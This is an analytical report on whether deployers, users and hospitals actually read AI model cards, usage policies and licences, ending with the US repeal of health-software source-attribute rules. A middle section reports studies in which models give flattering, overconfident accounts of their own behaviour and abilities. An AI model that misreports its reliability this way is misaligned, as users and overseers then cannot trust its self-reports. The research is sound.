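According to Facchini, Google openly began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026. The 3.7 card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for acceptable uses, so a deployer who kept requesting 3.7 would have read rules written for 3.6 while using 3.8.

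Deployers also change a model's behaviour through the instructions they give it. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write a function that finds the largest item in a list, and two of its five programs used a loop (a block of code that repeats). When they also asked for three variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_", words that programmers associate with loops, all five programs used a loop, although the instruction did not require one. The effect was harmless, but a deployer's instructions may run to several pages, and the developer cannot test every combination in advance.

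A model card may soon describe a different version of the system from the one in use, so people have more reason to leave it unread than they have with a manual. Even a conscientious reader who finds, opens and understands the card can act on information about another version.

The mismatch is avoidable. Facchini's argument does not apply to deployers who run a model on their own computers, because they decide when it changes. Abraham and Bucknall also found that Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents. An evaluator who records the code can later check whether the model has changed.

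### Errors that look like good answers

A typist who pressed the space bar on an early word processor and erased a letter could see at once that something was wrong. A language model's errors can be harder to notice because its false statements can be as fluent as its true ones. Some lawyers have filed court citations that a model invented.

Bias can be harder to spot than an invented fact. In Facchini's experiment, each answer covered one startup and said whether the model would invest and, if so, how much. The bias became visible only when Facchini compared the answers for founders who had identical pitches but different names or universities. A real fund sees each pitch from one founder, so it never gets that comparison.

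People do catch some errors, and OpenAI built one of its tests for GPT-5.6 from conversations that users had flagged as containing factual mistakes. That set leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. To look for errors in the new answers, OpenAI used another model with web access, which is more checking than most people would do for an everyday question.

Trial and error works well when the program shows people what they have done. With a language model, people can learn by trial and error how to get an answer they like without learning whether the answer is correct. If they think it is, they don't feel stuck, so they have no reason to look for help.

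So AI users have more to gain from a warning about errors than word processor users do, but less prompts them to open the document that contains it. This conclusion depends on what the errors look like, and the share that users miss will vary with the task and with how much they already know.

### Readers who are not users

Most people who open a manual want to use the product. Abraham and Bucknall point out that regulators and researchers also read system cards, and treat the results in them as evidence about a model.

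Some of these readers are interested mainly in the developer's reporting. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, compared Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the aim was to assess how open and verifiable the documentation was, not to evaluate the models.

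Some people read a model's card because they can't use the model yet. Before the general release of GPT-5.6, Mowshowitz used its system card as "the best hint" of how good the model would be (*GPT-5.6*). Lyndsay uses cards for another purpose, giving them to software testers so they can learn from how AI companies test.

For all these people, reading the card is the task, so production bias keeps them reading, and we can learn little about them from the research on manuals. Their visits also make it harder to tell whether cards reach deployers, because a visit count would not distinguish a reviewer who studied the card for a day from an engineer who closed it after ten seconds.

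### Rules that work unread

A manual can warn people not to use a product in a certain way but can't stop them, whereas an AI product can refuse the request. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. When OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18, the model also applies stricter limits on subjects such as age-restricted goods, sexual content and dangerous challenges, whether or not the user has read a policy.

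Developers can also close accounts. Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, 1.45 million in the second half, and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. In the second half of 2025, banned users filed 52,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of the number of appeals.

These totals do not show how many people broke the usage policy, because Anthropic can also act against accounts that breach its terms of service or its rules on supported regions. A rise in bans could come from more users, more abuse or better detection. The totals also do not show who had read the rules, because Anthropic can ban both people who broke them deliberately and people who had never seen them.

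Companies can also lose access. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models under a contract clause on competing products, according to Abraham and Bucknall. Press reports at the time mentioned benchmarking (testing one model against others) among Anthropic's concerns.

Research on manuals is less relevant to prohibited uses, because an AI system can prevent harm by refusing a request even if the user has not seen the policy. People tend to look for documentation when they are stuck, so a refusal may also lead a few users with legitimate requests to read the policy.

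Refusals are a much weaker substitute for the other contents of a model card. A system can decline to help with an attack if it recognises the request, but it can't easily detect that a user trusts an ordinary answer too much. Warnings about factual errors or weak performance on a particular task still help only if someone reads them or a deployer builds them into the product.

### Asking the model about itself

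Office workers with a software problem often ask a colleague instead of opening the manual. People who use an AI assistant can ask the assistant itself. Some assistants can look up their own documentation, and their answers may then be as good as the document. Recent studies have tested how models answer without looking it up.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine sets of tests and 12 model configurations from six laboratories. For example, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed, in each of several school and university subjects. They then asked the model to predict those rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour, where 1 means the patterns match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

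The average correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the researchers showed the models the exact test questions. When they asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28, and the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. The models' answers seem to reflect a general picture of AI assistants more than the models' own behaviour.

The models' predictions about themselves were also flattering. For behaviors where a high rate would be harmful, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer under pressure in any subject, but it sometimes did.

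Larger models were not detectably better on the four sets of tests that allowed a comparison, but the results don't rule out a small improvement. The large models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

Zeng and colleagues asked models more specific questions, such as whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. A model whose answers change in only 5% of cases can be right 95% of the time by always predicting "no", so the researchers gave credit only for doing better than that. Models showed some, but limited, skill.

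In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school math problem. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini did so in all ten. Both models answered no when asked separately whether the statement would change their answer. Claude Opus 4.7 also wrongly predicted that certain variable names would not affect its code, although they led it to write loops.

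Models also tend to overrate their abilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones. On longer tasks, however, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

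Models' self-reports have some value in some settings. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can largely identify which factual questions they can answer, and that some can detect concepts researchers have inserted into their internal workings. It also cites work in which models' descriptions of their personalities were stable but did not match their behaviour. Zeng and colleagues trained models to make better predictions about themselves, which also helped somewhat on kinds of question not used in the training.

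People can ask a model about itself instead of reading its card, but models' predictions of their own behaviour only weakly match what they do. Asking is easier than finding and opening a document, so it probably makes people even less likely to consult one. The answer may also be less reliable than a colleague's and more favourable to the product. Blandfort and Pawar suggest asking about AI agents in general, which is about as accurate and less biased, but that gives little help to someone choosing between two models.

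### Medicines, aircraft and enterprise software

A sceptic could reply that other industries have dealt with most of these problems for decades. Medicine leaflets list risks that manufacturers found by testing, including some too rare for a single patient to notice, and manufacturers revise the leaflets when they learn of new side effects. Aircraft manuals also change during an aircraft's life. Enterprise software, such as a company's accounting system, can change overnight if the supplier runs it online, and an administrator can block functions without asking staff to read a policy.

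The comparison with medicines and aircraft holds for discovery by testing, updates, hidden errors and automatic enforcement, none of which is unique to AI. It is weaker on the range of tasks. Doctors sometimes prescribe a medicine for a condition that its leaflet doesn't mention, but that range is much narrower than an AI system's, which can include writing contracts and checking software. AI systems can also generate fluent answers about their own reliability, which medicines and aircraft can't do.

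Medicine and aviation depend on trained people as well as documents. A doctor can choose a medicine and explain its risks, and a pharmacist can check the prescription. Pilots train on an aircraft before they carry passengers. Studying the documentation is part of these jobs, so patients and passengers don't have to do all of it themselves. A person who subscribes to a chatbot at home usually has nobody to do this for them.

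For a company that deploys AI, the closest comparison is enterprise software. An administrator can read the release notes, test an update and tell everyone else what has changed. Model cards could work the same way if someone at the company is assigned to read them and the developer makes clear which version of the model each card describes.

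## Do the people who build on a model use its card?

Most of the research on deployers concerns Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Anyone else can then download the model, run it on their own computers, adapt it and build it into a product. Hugging Face displays the card on the model's page, so deployers who visit the page will find it, but researchers know much less about whether they read it. Researchers have counted empty sections, downloads, forum questions and missing licences, but none of the large studies recorded who opened a card.

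### Cards with the limitations left blank

Deployers can learn a model's limits from its card only if the developer has described them there. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The study then used keywords to detect which of the usual sections each card contained.

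| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they had trained the model, but fewer than one in five wrote about its limitations. Even among the 100 most downloaded models, 61% of the cards had no limitations section. Only 8% of the sections on a model's uses warned against improper or unsuitable uses.

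These figures predate ChatGPT, and the leading cards have since changed. But of the five trending models that Puhlfürß and colleagues picked in early 2025, only two had a card that assessed the risks of using the model. Among the five models whose cards earlier studies had praised, four had such a card.

The gaps may exist partly because limitations are hard to write about. In Hugging Face's *User Studies* (2022), eight people ranked the sections of a card by how easy they were to write, and agreed that uses, limitations and risks were the hardest.

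### An experiment that tracked downloads

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card changes what deployers do. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each. The new cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. For comparison, the researchers picked 92 similar models and did not change their cards.

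They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards, and estimated the effect as:

effect = change for models with new cards − change for comparison models

The researchers added 26 of the cards in the week of 7 November 2022. Downloads of those models rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models, so the new cards made practically no difference. They added the other 16 cards a week later. Downloads of those models rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. If all 42 models count equally, downloads rose by an average of about 12%, mostly because of the second group.

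Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect on the 26 models. This explanation is weak, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models were subject to the same holiday. They also mention the small sample, which is a more likely reason for the difference. The experiment no longer appears in the abstract of the journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, though it may still be in the article.

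Even a clear rise in downloads would be weak evidence that people read the cards. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts a download whenever it receives a request for certain files, usually a settings file called "config.json", including requests that ask only for details about the file. The card is in a different file, and a program can fetch a model by name without anyone visiting its page. Hugging Face also does not remove repeat downloads by the same user, so a firm whose servers fetch a model every morning can add more to the total than several engineers who each study the card and download the model once.

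A new card could increase downloads even if nobody reads past its first line, because it makes the model look better maintained and the labels in its header can make the model easier to find in a search. The experiment may therefore have measured whether people found or trusted the model, rather than whether they read its card.

Reading a card can also reduce a model's downloads, because a deployer who learns that the model cuts off long documents may choose another one. Some models would therefore lose downloads if developers wrote honest cards and deployers read them carefully.

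### Questions that the card could have answered

Forum questions are better evidence of what deployers want to know. Models on Hugging Face have a discussion page where people can ask the developer or one another for help. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2025), in *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, collected 11,278 discussions from May 2022 to January 2024 that contained questions. They read a random sample, found 419 questions in it, and worked out where each answer would belong in the card format that Mitchell and colleagues proposed.

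Of the questions, 178 (42.5%) fit the format. These included 28 about how the developer had trained the model, 28 about its intended uses and 21 about its licence. None fell under ethical considerations or caveats. Of the questions that did not fit, 82 were about how to use the model, 41 about particular errors and 19 about memory or hardware.

People mostly wanted to get the model working, as the research on production bias would predict. A few asked about limits. Ten questions were about uses outside the model's intended scope, though most of these were about how one model differed from another. People also repeatedly asked whether they could use a model commercially or redistribute it, so at least some deployers care about the licence terms.

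Toma and colleagues also checked the version of the card that was online before each question was asked. For 22 questions, about 5% of the sample, the card already contained the answer. The people who asked them may not have opened the card, or may have missed or misunderstood the passage. The researchers concluded that cards should be easier to navigate and search.

Most of the people who posted a question could not have found the answer in the model's card, so the sample is more informative about the cards than about deployers. The 5% figure can't be used to estimate how many deployers skip the card, because people who found their answer in a card had no reason to post, and people who gave up on a model did not post either.

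Asking on Hugging Face is also less convenient than asking a colleague. About 43% of the discussions got a reply within a day, but 29% were still open with no reply when the researchers collected them. Most cards are short, so it would usually make sense to check the card before posting, and some of the people who posted probably had.

### Interviews with practitioners

Interviews can reveal reasons that don't show up in counts, but the ones on model cards involve small or unusual groups. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed people who reuse models from Hugging Face about how they select models and what makes them trust one. The information interviewees considered included a model's provenance (where it came from) and practical matters such as hardware requirements, speed, licensing and cost.

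To recruit participants, the researchers ranked Hugging Face users by how many models they had contributed and wrote to those at the top. The participants had each contributed between four and 2,500 models. People with that much experience know where to find a card and what its terms mean, so their habits may differ a lot from those of an engineer at a small firm choosing a model for the first time.

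For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan and colleagues interviewed people who used language models or other machine learning but had no university training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. In the hour-long interviews, participants described the documentation they used and then thought aloud while exploring a card. This method can show whether people understand a card and find what they want in it, but not whether they would have opened it at work.

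The eight people in Hugging Face's study included two machine learning engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant. When asked what they needed to know about a model, three mentioned its task or domain, two mentioned its training, and two mentioned how to use it, with code. When they ranked the sections of a card in the order they would read them, "Bias, Risks and Limitations" came second.

This ranking contrasts with Toma and colleagues' sample, in which nobody asked about caveats or ethical considerations. The survey's design may have influenced the ranking, since respondents put the sections in nearly the same order as the question listed them. Respondents may also have overstated how early they read about risks because the company asking them publishes model cards. The forum questions come from people with real problems to solve, so they are probably better evidence of what deployers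 look for once they have started work. The survey may still be accurate about what people look for earlier, when they are deciding whether to adopt a model.

### Popular models and longer cards

If deployers chose models partly by their safety information, models with more of it might get more downloads. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern among the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They counted the words in each card related to risk categories such as information security and harmful bias. Differences in downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in these counts.

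The counts depended much more on who made the model. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many of the words, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Chae and colleagues conclude that developers' own habits, rather than demand from deployers, determine what they disclose.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, seem to have found the opposite. They compared 66,909 models on Hugging Face in February 2026 and found that popular models had longer cards. The median card was 451 words long for the most-downloaded 10% of models and 234 for the least-downloaded 80%. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to papers and software.

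The difference in length is real but modest. Wu and colleagues report a Cliff's delta of 0.296, which is the chance that a randomly chosen popular model has a longer card than a randomly chosen unpopular one, minus the chance that it has a shorter one. If ties are rare, the popular model has the longer card in (1 + 0.296) ÷ 2, or about 65%, of such pairs.

Both findings can be correct because the researchers measured different things. A developer can double the length of a card by adding installation instructions and code, without adding anything about safety. Wu and colleagues counted words, code blocks and links but did not measure safety content across their sample. A keyword check of the 18 popular cards they read found material on intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse in 12.

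Another difference is that Chae and colleagues sampled only extremely popular models, whereas Wu and colleagues compared popular models with obscure ones. A pattern that holds across the whole site can disappear among the top 500. Liang and colleagues' figures from 2022 fit this explanation, since limitations sections were more than twice as common among the top 100 models as among all models with cards.

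Neither result shows that deployers read the cards. Large companies have staff to write long cards and reputations that attract downloads regardless of their cards. A developer may also expand a card after a model becomes popular and people start asking questions. Wu and colleagues state that their findings are not causal.

Chae and colleagues' result is some evidence that safety information has little influence on which of the leading models people download. The evidence would be stronger if they had measured the quality of the information. They point out that many safety sections contain only broad warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", and don't describe what the developer tested. Such a warning adds to the word count but doesn't help a deployer choose between two models, so someone who read both cards could reasonably ignore it.

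### Usage policies that the card does not mention

A deployer also needs to know what the developer prohibits. Of the 500 models in Chae and colleagues' sample, 498 (99.6%) had a card, but only 106 (21.2%) referred to a usage policy.

Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues did not count it because neither the models' cards nor their licences refer to it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so counting them as having a policy would raise the share of models with one to about 40%. People reading the Qwen cards would still have to find the policy for themselves.

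Even deployers who find a policy may have good reason to think it doesn't apply. Most developers on Hugging Face publish a licence, which gives others legal permission to copy, change and use the model. In the sample, 61.4% of models had a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. These licences come from open-source software and let people do almost anything with a work if they keep its copyright notice and the licence text.

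Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to a work without restricting how it is used, and lists all the conditions for redistributing it. If the developer also publishes a policy that forbids certain uses, the two documents conflict. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence will often override the policy. The conflict is hard to avoid because the Open Source Initiative does not approve licences that exclude particular fields of use.

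A usage policy restricts what deployers may do, so it generally binds them only after they agree to it or receive fair notice. An open-source licence can take effect without the recipient's agreement because it gives permission. According to Chae and colleagues, US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. A policy that the card doesn't mention is even harder to enforce.

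Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer has few other ways to enforce the policy, because it usually can't see what they do with the model or take it back. Anthropic, by contrast, can close the account of a customer who breaks its rules.

Some developers put the restrictions in the licence itself. Meta does this for Llama, and the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) were written for this purpose. In Chae and colleagues' sample, 17.8% of models had a licence with a built-in usage policy. In a wider survey of Hugging Face, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) found RAIL licences on 12.1% of models and open-source licences on 61.5%. The restrictions and their wording differ between licences, so a deployer who uses several models may have to read several sets of rules.

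### Restrictions after a model changes hands

Many deployers use a version of a model that someone else has modified. The original rules reach these deployers only if everyone who republishes the model passes the rules on. Laufer and colleagues compared about 320,000 fine-tuned models with the models they came from and found that the licence had changed in 15% of cases, mostly from restrictive licences towards permissive or open-source ones.

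Google's Gemma licence prohibits certain uses, including sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include a copy of the agreement. When people who fine-tuned Gemma models changed the licence, they most often replaced it with Apache 2.0 or MIT, which do not restrict how a model is used.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Some may also have picked a familiar licence from a list without reading the original. The data don't show whether developers ignored the terms or never opened them. Either way, a deployer who reads the modified model's card and obeys its licence can still break the original developer's rules.

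The rest of the documentation also shrinks. A modified model's card is on average about half as long as the original's. There are exceptions, especially for popular models. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) notes that cards for modified models often extend the original card, and gives the example of a compressed version of Llama 2 whose card combines information about the original and the new version.

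Most restrictions disappear when a software firm or hobbyist builds a model into an application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced popular models into 136,375 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They checked that each project's code loaded the model and did not just mention it. In 35.5% of the links between a model and an application, a permissive licence had replaced a restrictive one.

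Licences written for AI models often restrict particular uses, and just 0.4% of the applications built on models under these licences kept a licence of the same type. The figure was 6.7% for licences that forbid commercial use and 91.9% for permissive ones. Jewitt and colleagues also built a tool that suggests compatible licences, and it found at least one for 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. Most of these developers could therefore have complied by choosing a different licence.

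These figures measure whether developers passed the terms on, which is only one way of acting on a document. They don't show how many people used a model for a forbidden purpose. An application's licence may also cover only its own code, while the program downloads the model separately from Hugging Face, so a permissive licence on the code doesn't necessarily mean the programmer claimed to have changed the model's terms. But many AI licences require applications to include the original terms even when their own code has a different licence. If an application leaves those terms out, anyone who reads only its documents won't see the restrictions.

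Dislike of restrictions doesn't seem to be the only reason deployers drop these terms. A later audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), checked whether people kept the notices that permissive licences require. Keeping them takes almost no effort, since a programmer only has to copy some text. Yet even when a model came with a complete licence and copyright notice, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice.

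Of the models labelled with a permissive licence, 95.8% lacked the licence's full text. For these models, the failure began with the developer, and even a careful deployer would have had to get the text from somewhere else.

The same audit found that 74.2% of the applications had a proper licence and copyright notice of their own. Many programmers therefore know how to document a licence but leave out the notice for the model they use, possibly because they load it with a line of code and never visit the page where its terms appear.

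Chae and colleagues expect documents to work better for deployers than for consumers, because deployers have more technical knowledge. The licence audits are a reason to doubt this, at least for legal terms. Deployers may take test results more seriously, because ignoring a model's weaknesses can leave them with a product that doesn't work, while a missing licence notice may never cause them any trouble.

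## What happened when US hospital software had to carry AI model cards?

Hospitals have more reason than most deployers to care about a model's weaknesses, because a poor tool can harm patients. Since the start of 2025, US rules have required makers of certified health-record software to give users a standard set of facts about any predictive tool they supply with it. In October 2026 the government decided to end this requirement from 28 December. Officials had argued that there was no public evidence of anyone using the information, but they gave no figures for how many people had opened it.

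### The rule and the 31 source attributes

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies electronic health record software, which hospitals and doctors use to store patients' notes, test results and prescriptions. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software for some programs run by Medicare, the federal health insurer for older people. According to HHS (2023), more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified software.

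ONC (2024) published the rule, known as HTI-1, on 9 January 2024. It set new requirements for "decision support interventions", ONC's term for software features that help clinicians make decisions. According to a law firm's summary, Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the predictive kind is defined as technology that uses relationships learned from training data to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. One example is an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A warning based on a fixed rule written by a programmer would not count, because the rule was not learned from data.

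Developers did not have to offer predictive tools, but those who did had to provide 31 facts about each one, called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on health care AI, lists what they covered:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it was meant for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
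- how its developer validated it and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it.

This list is close to the one that Mitchell and colleagues proposed for model cards. ONC's web page about the repeal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, calls these the AI "model card" requirements. Unlike developers on Hugging Face, health-record companies could not leave out the limitations or invent their own headings.

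*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) describes screens in the software that displayed the model cards' source attributes to clinicians at the point of care. A smaller group of users could also write or revise the attributes, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health information technology association. Certified software had to let these users export feedback on decision support, including the tool, the action taken, the user, the date, the location and any comments. The export did not have to record whether the user had looked at the source attributes.

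Putting information in the software does not ensure that people find it. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), a leaflet from the month before the requirement took effect, advised clinicians to say "show me the source attributes!" to their leadership and their software's developer. ONC evidently did not assume that clinicians would come across the attributes during ordinary work. A nurse who missed the leaflet might use a sepsis alert every day without knowing that its attributes existed.

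### A proposal to repeal the rule within a year

Developers had until 31 December 2024 to update their software, and hospitals began to receive the new versions in early 2025. On 20 January, President Trump revoked two executive orders that ONC had cited when it adopted the rule, one on racial equity and one on safe AI. Three days later, he ordered agencies to review actions they had taken under the revoked AI order. By then the attributes had been available for about three weeks, too short a time to learn much about their use.

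In April, the EHR Association, which represents the makers of health-record software, sent ONC suggestions for deregulation. ONC, then called ASTP/ONC, published its proposal on 29 December 2025, just under a year after the requirement took effect. The proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), known as HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revised seven others, including the one that contained the source attributes.

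In its first argument for dropping the attributes, ASTP/ONC cited developers' reports that most clinical users "lack the time or technical background" to engage with them during care. The agency added that it had "no publicly available evidence" that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified even one attribute. It also had no public evidence that the requirement had improved patient care, for example by leading a hospital to remove an untested algorithm or to test one on its own patients' data. It concluded that its earlier assumption that the information would be valuable "was incorrect".

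ONC also said that the benefits it had predicted were "not being realized". In 2024 it had expected better information to help hospitals choose more accurate tools, and had estimated that better sepsis detection alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. The agency now wrote that it had not seen published research showing that source attributes had improved how organisations evaluate and use AI.

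That estimate was a forecast, and one year is a short time to test it. A hospital would have to read the attributes, replace its sepsis tool with a better one and treat enough patients for a difference to appear. Researchers would then have to compare its results with other hospitals' and publish the comparison.

The EHR Association also objected that ONC imposed rigorous requirements on certified software but not on other companies selling similar AI, calling this "simply unacceptable." ONC acknowledged that its limited authority prevented it from treating similar products alike. The objection is about fairness between companies and would apply even if every doctor read the attributes.

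Finally, the agency wanted to promote innovation and comply with the January 2025 order. Developers had called the requirements "burdensome and detrimental" to innovation. In the same passage, ASTP/ONC mentions a separate requirement that was costly, "with questionable value". It made developers support predictive tools that used any item in a national set of health data, including items such as phone numbers that the tools were unlikely to need.

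### What the agency knew about use

The claims in the proposal that bear on whether the attributes reached people rest on very little evidence.

| Claim | Evidence the agency cited | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Most clinical users lack the time or technical background | A letter from the EHR Association | Opening and understanding |
| Nobody is known to have accessed an attribute | The absence of public evidence | Opening |
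| No hospital is known to have removed or tested an algorithm because of the attributes | The absence of public evidence | Acting |
| The predicted savings have not appeared | The absence of published research | Acting |

The developers' claim about clinicians is plausible. A nurse who sees a sepsis alert has a patient to treat, and production bias would lead most people to get on with the treatment. But the EHR Association's members had to pay for the screens and wanted the requirement removed, so they were not neutral. Their claim was also about clinical users, and ASTP/ONC extended it to administrators without citing a letter, survey or log about them.

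The agency had better evidence for some other parts of its proposal. When it proposed dropping a criterion for reconciling patients' records from different sources, it cited 2024 usage counts from three large developers. One of them, Epic, reported that its customers had reconciled 66 million medications, 7 million allergies and 40 million health problems. For two criteria on marking records as restricted, the agency reported that only 35 products were certified to one and 36 to the other, out of 707 active certifications.

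The 2024 reports could not have covered source attributes, because hospitals did not have them until 2025. But the reports show that developers can count how often clinicians use a particular function. The agency could have learned far more from a log of who opened the attributes, and from which department, than from the lack of public evidence.

How much that lack of evidence means depends on how likely evidence was to appear if people were using the attributes. If d is the chance that public evidence would have appeared in that case, and u is the probability of use that someone would have assigned beforehand, then the probability after finding no evidence is

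u × (1 − d) ÷ [u × (1 − d) + (1 − u)]

Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that hospital staff were using the attributes (u = 0.5). If use had a 10% chance of becoming public within a year, finding no evidence lowers that probability to 47% (0.45 ÷ 0.95). If the chance was 80%, the probability drops to 17% (0.1 ÷ 0.6).

These numbers are only illustrations, but the first is probably closer to the situation in 2025. A hospital has little reason to announce that an employee read a screen in its software, and academic studies often take more than a year to complete and publish. The agency was right that nobody had demonstrated a benefit, but it did not have enough evidence to conclude that nobody had used the attributes.

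### The final rule

Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reported that ONC had significantly scaled back its proposal in the final rule. The final rule removed 14 criteria and revised seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. ONC still dropped the source attributes. It also ended the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. According to Pennic, that requirement had included federal audits of how developers monitored a tool's performance over time.

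GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress from the government's auditors, gives 28 October 2026 as the publication date and 28 December as the date most of the rule takes effect. By then the source attributes will have been in force for almost two years.

In the introduction to its rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says that removing "burdensome and unnecessary requirements" supports providers in caring for patients. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter that draws on press coverage, reports two more specific reasons for dropping the attributes: ONC had not seen benefits that justified the cost, and the requirements affected a relatively limited group of developers.

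A requirement on a few large developers could still give information to staff at most hospitals. The agency had noted in the proposal that three companies, Epic, Oracle and MEDITECH, provide most of the health-record systems in the United States.

Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's case differently. In its account, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The point about costs matches ONC's proposal, although ONC was relying on what developers had told it. The point about clinicians goes further than the proposal, where ONC said only that it knew of no public evidence of use and that developers had reported a lack of time.

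The proposal does not include the reason about other regulators. In it, the agency discussed the limits of its own authority and its work to align its policies with those of other regulators. The reason is also an incomplete justification, because Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. For those tools, the only federal protection left is the nondiscrimination rule, which does not address a tool that performs equally badly for everyone.

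HHS expects HTI-5 to save developers $108.1 million a year. Most accounts of the rule cite a total of about $1.55 billion, which is the annual savings divided by the 7% discount rate. Both figures cover all 21 removed or revised criteria, so neither can be used as the cost of the source attributes alone.

### The objection that officials looked at the wrong readers

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments on the source attributes opposed removing them. Some commenters argued that the real readers were the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, which decide whether to buy a tool and whether to keep using it. These teams act for the hospital as deployer, whereas the developers' evidence was about clinicians, who are end users.

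Official statements had mentioned both clinical users and health care organisations from the start. In its 2023 announcement, HHS emphasised that clinical users would be able to assess the algorithms behind their decisions. The agency later said that, in HTI-1, ONC had also expected the attributes to help health care organisations decide whether to adopt a tool. *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, a guide from AHIMA, an association of health information managers, likewise describes the attributes as a way for organisations to judge whether a predictive tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

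Counting how often such a document is opened could make it look useless even if it protects patients. Suppose one hospital analyst reads the attributes of 20 tools in a year, and the tools in use produce a million alerts that clinicians answer without reading any attributes. The number of openings would be 0.002% of the number of alerts, yet the analyst may have rejected the worst tool before it was used on any patient. This is one version of the argument that a few expert readers can protect everyone else.

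Procurement teams had a reason to read the attributes, but that does not prove they did. They could have relied on a sales presentation, a recommendation from another hospital or their own tests. Commenters who objected that these teams were the real readers made a claim about use without a count to support it, as the agency had.

Gayed defends the decision and says developers had been paying engineers to build "a screen nobody read". He thinks ONC was sensible to keep federal requirements for security features, which buyers cannot easily check themselves, and to leave it to the market to decide how developers explain their AI.

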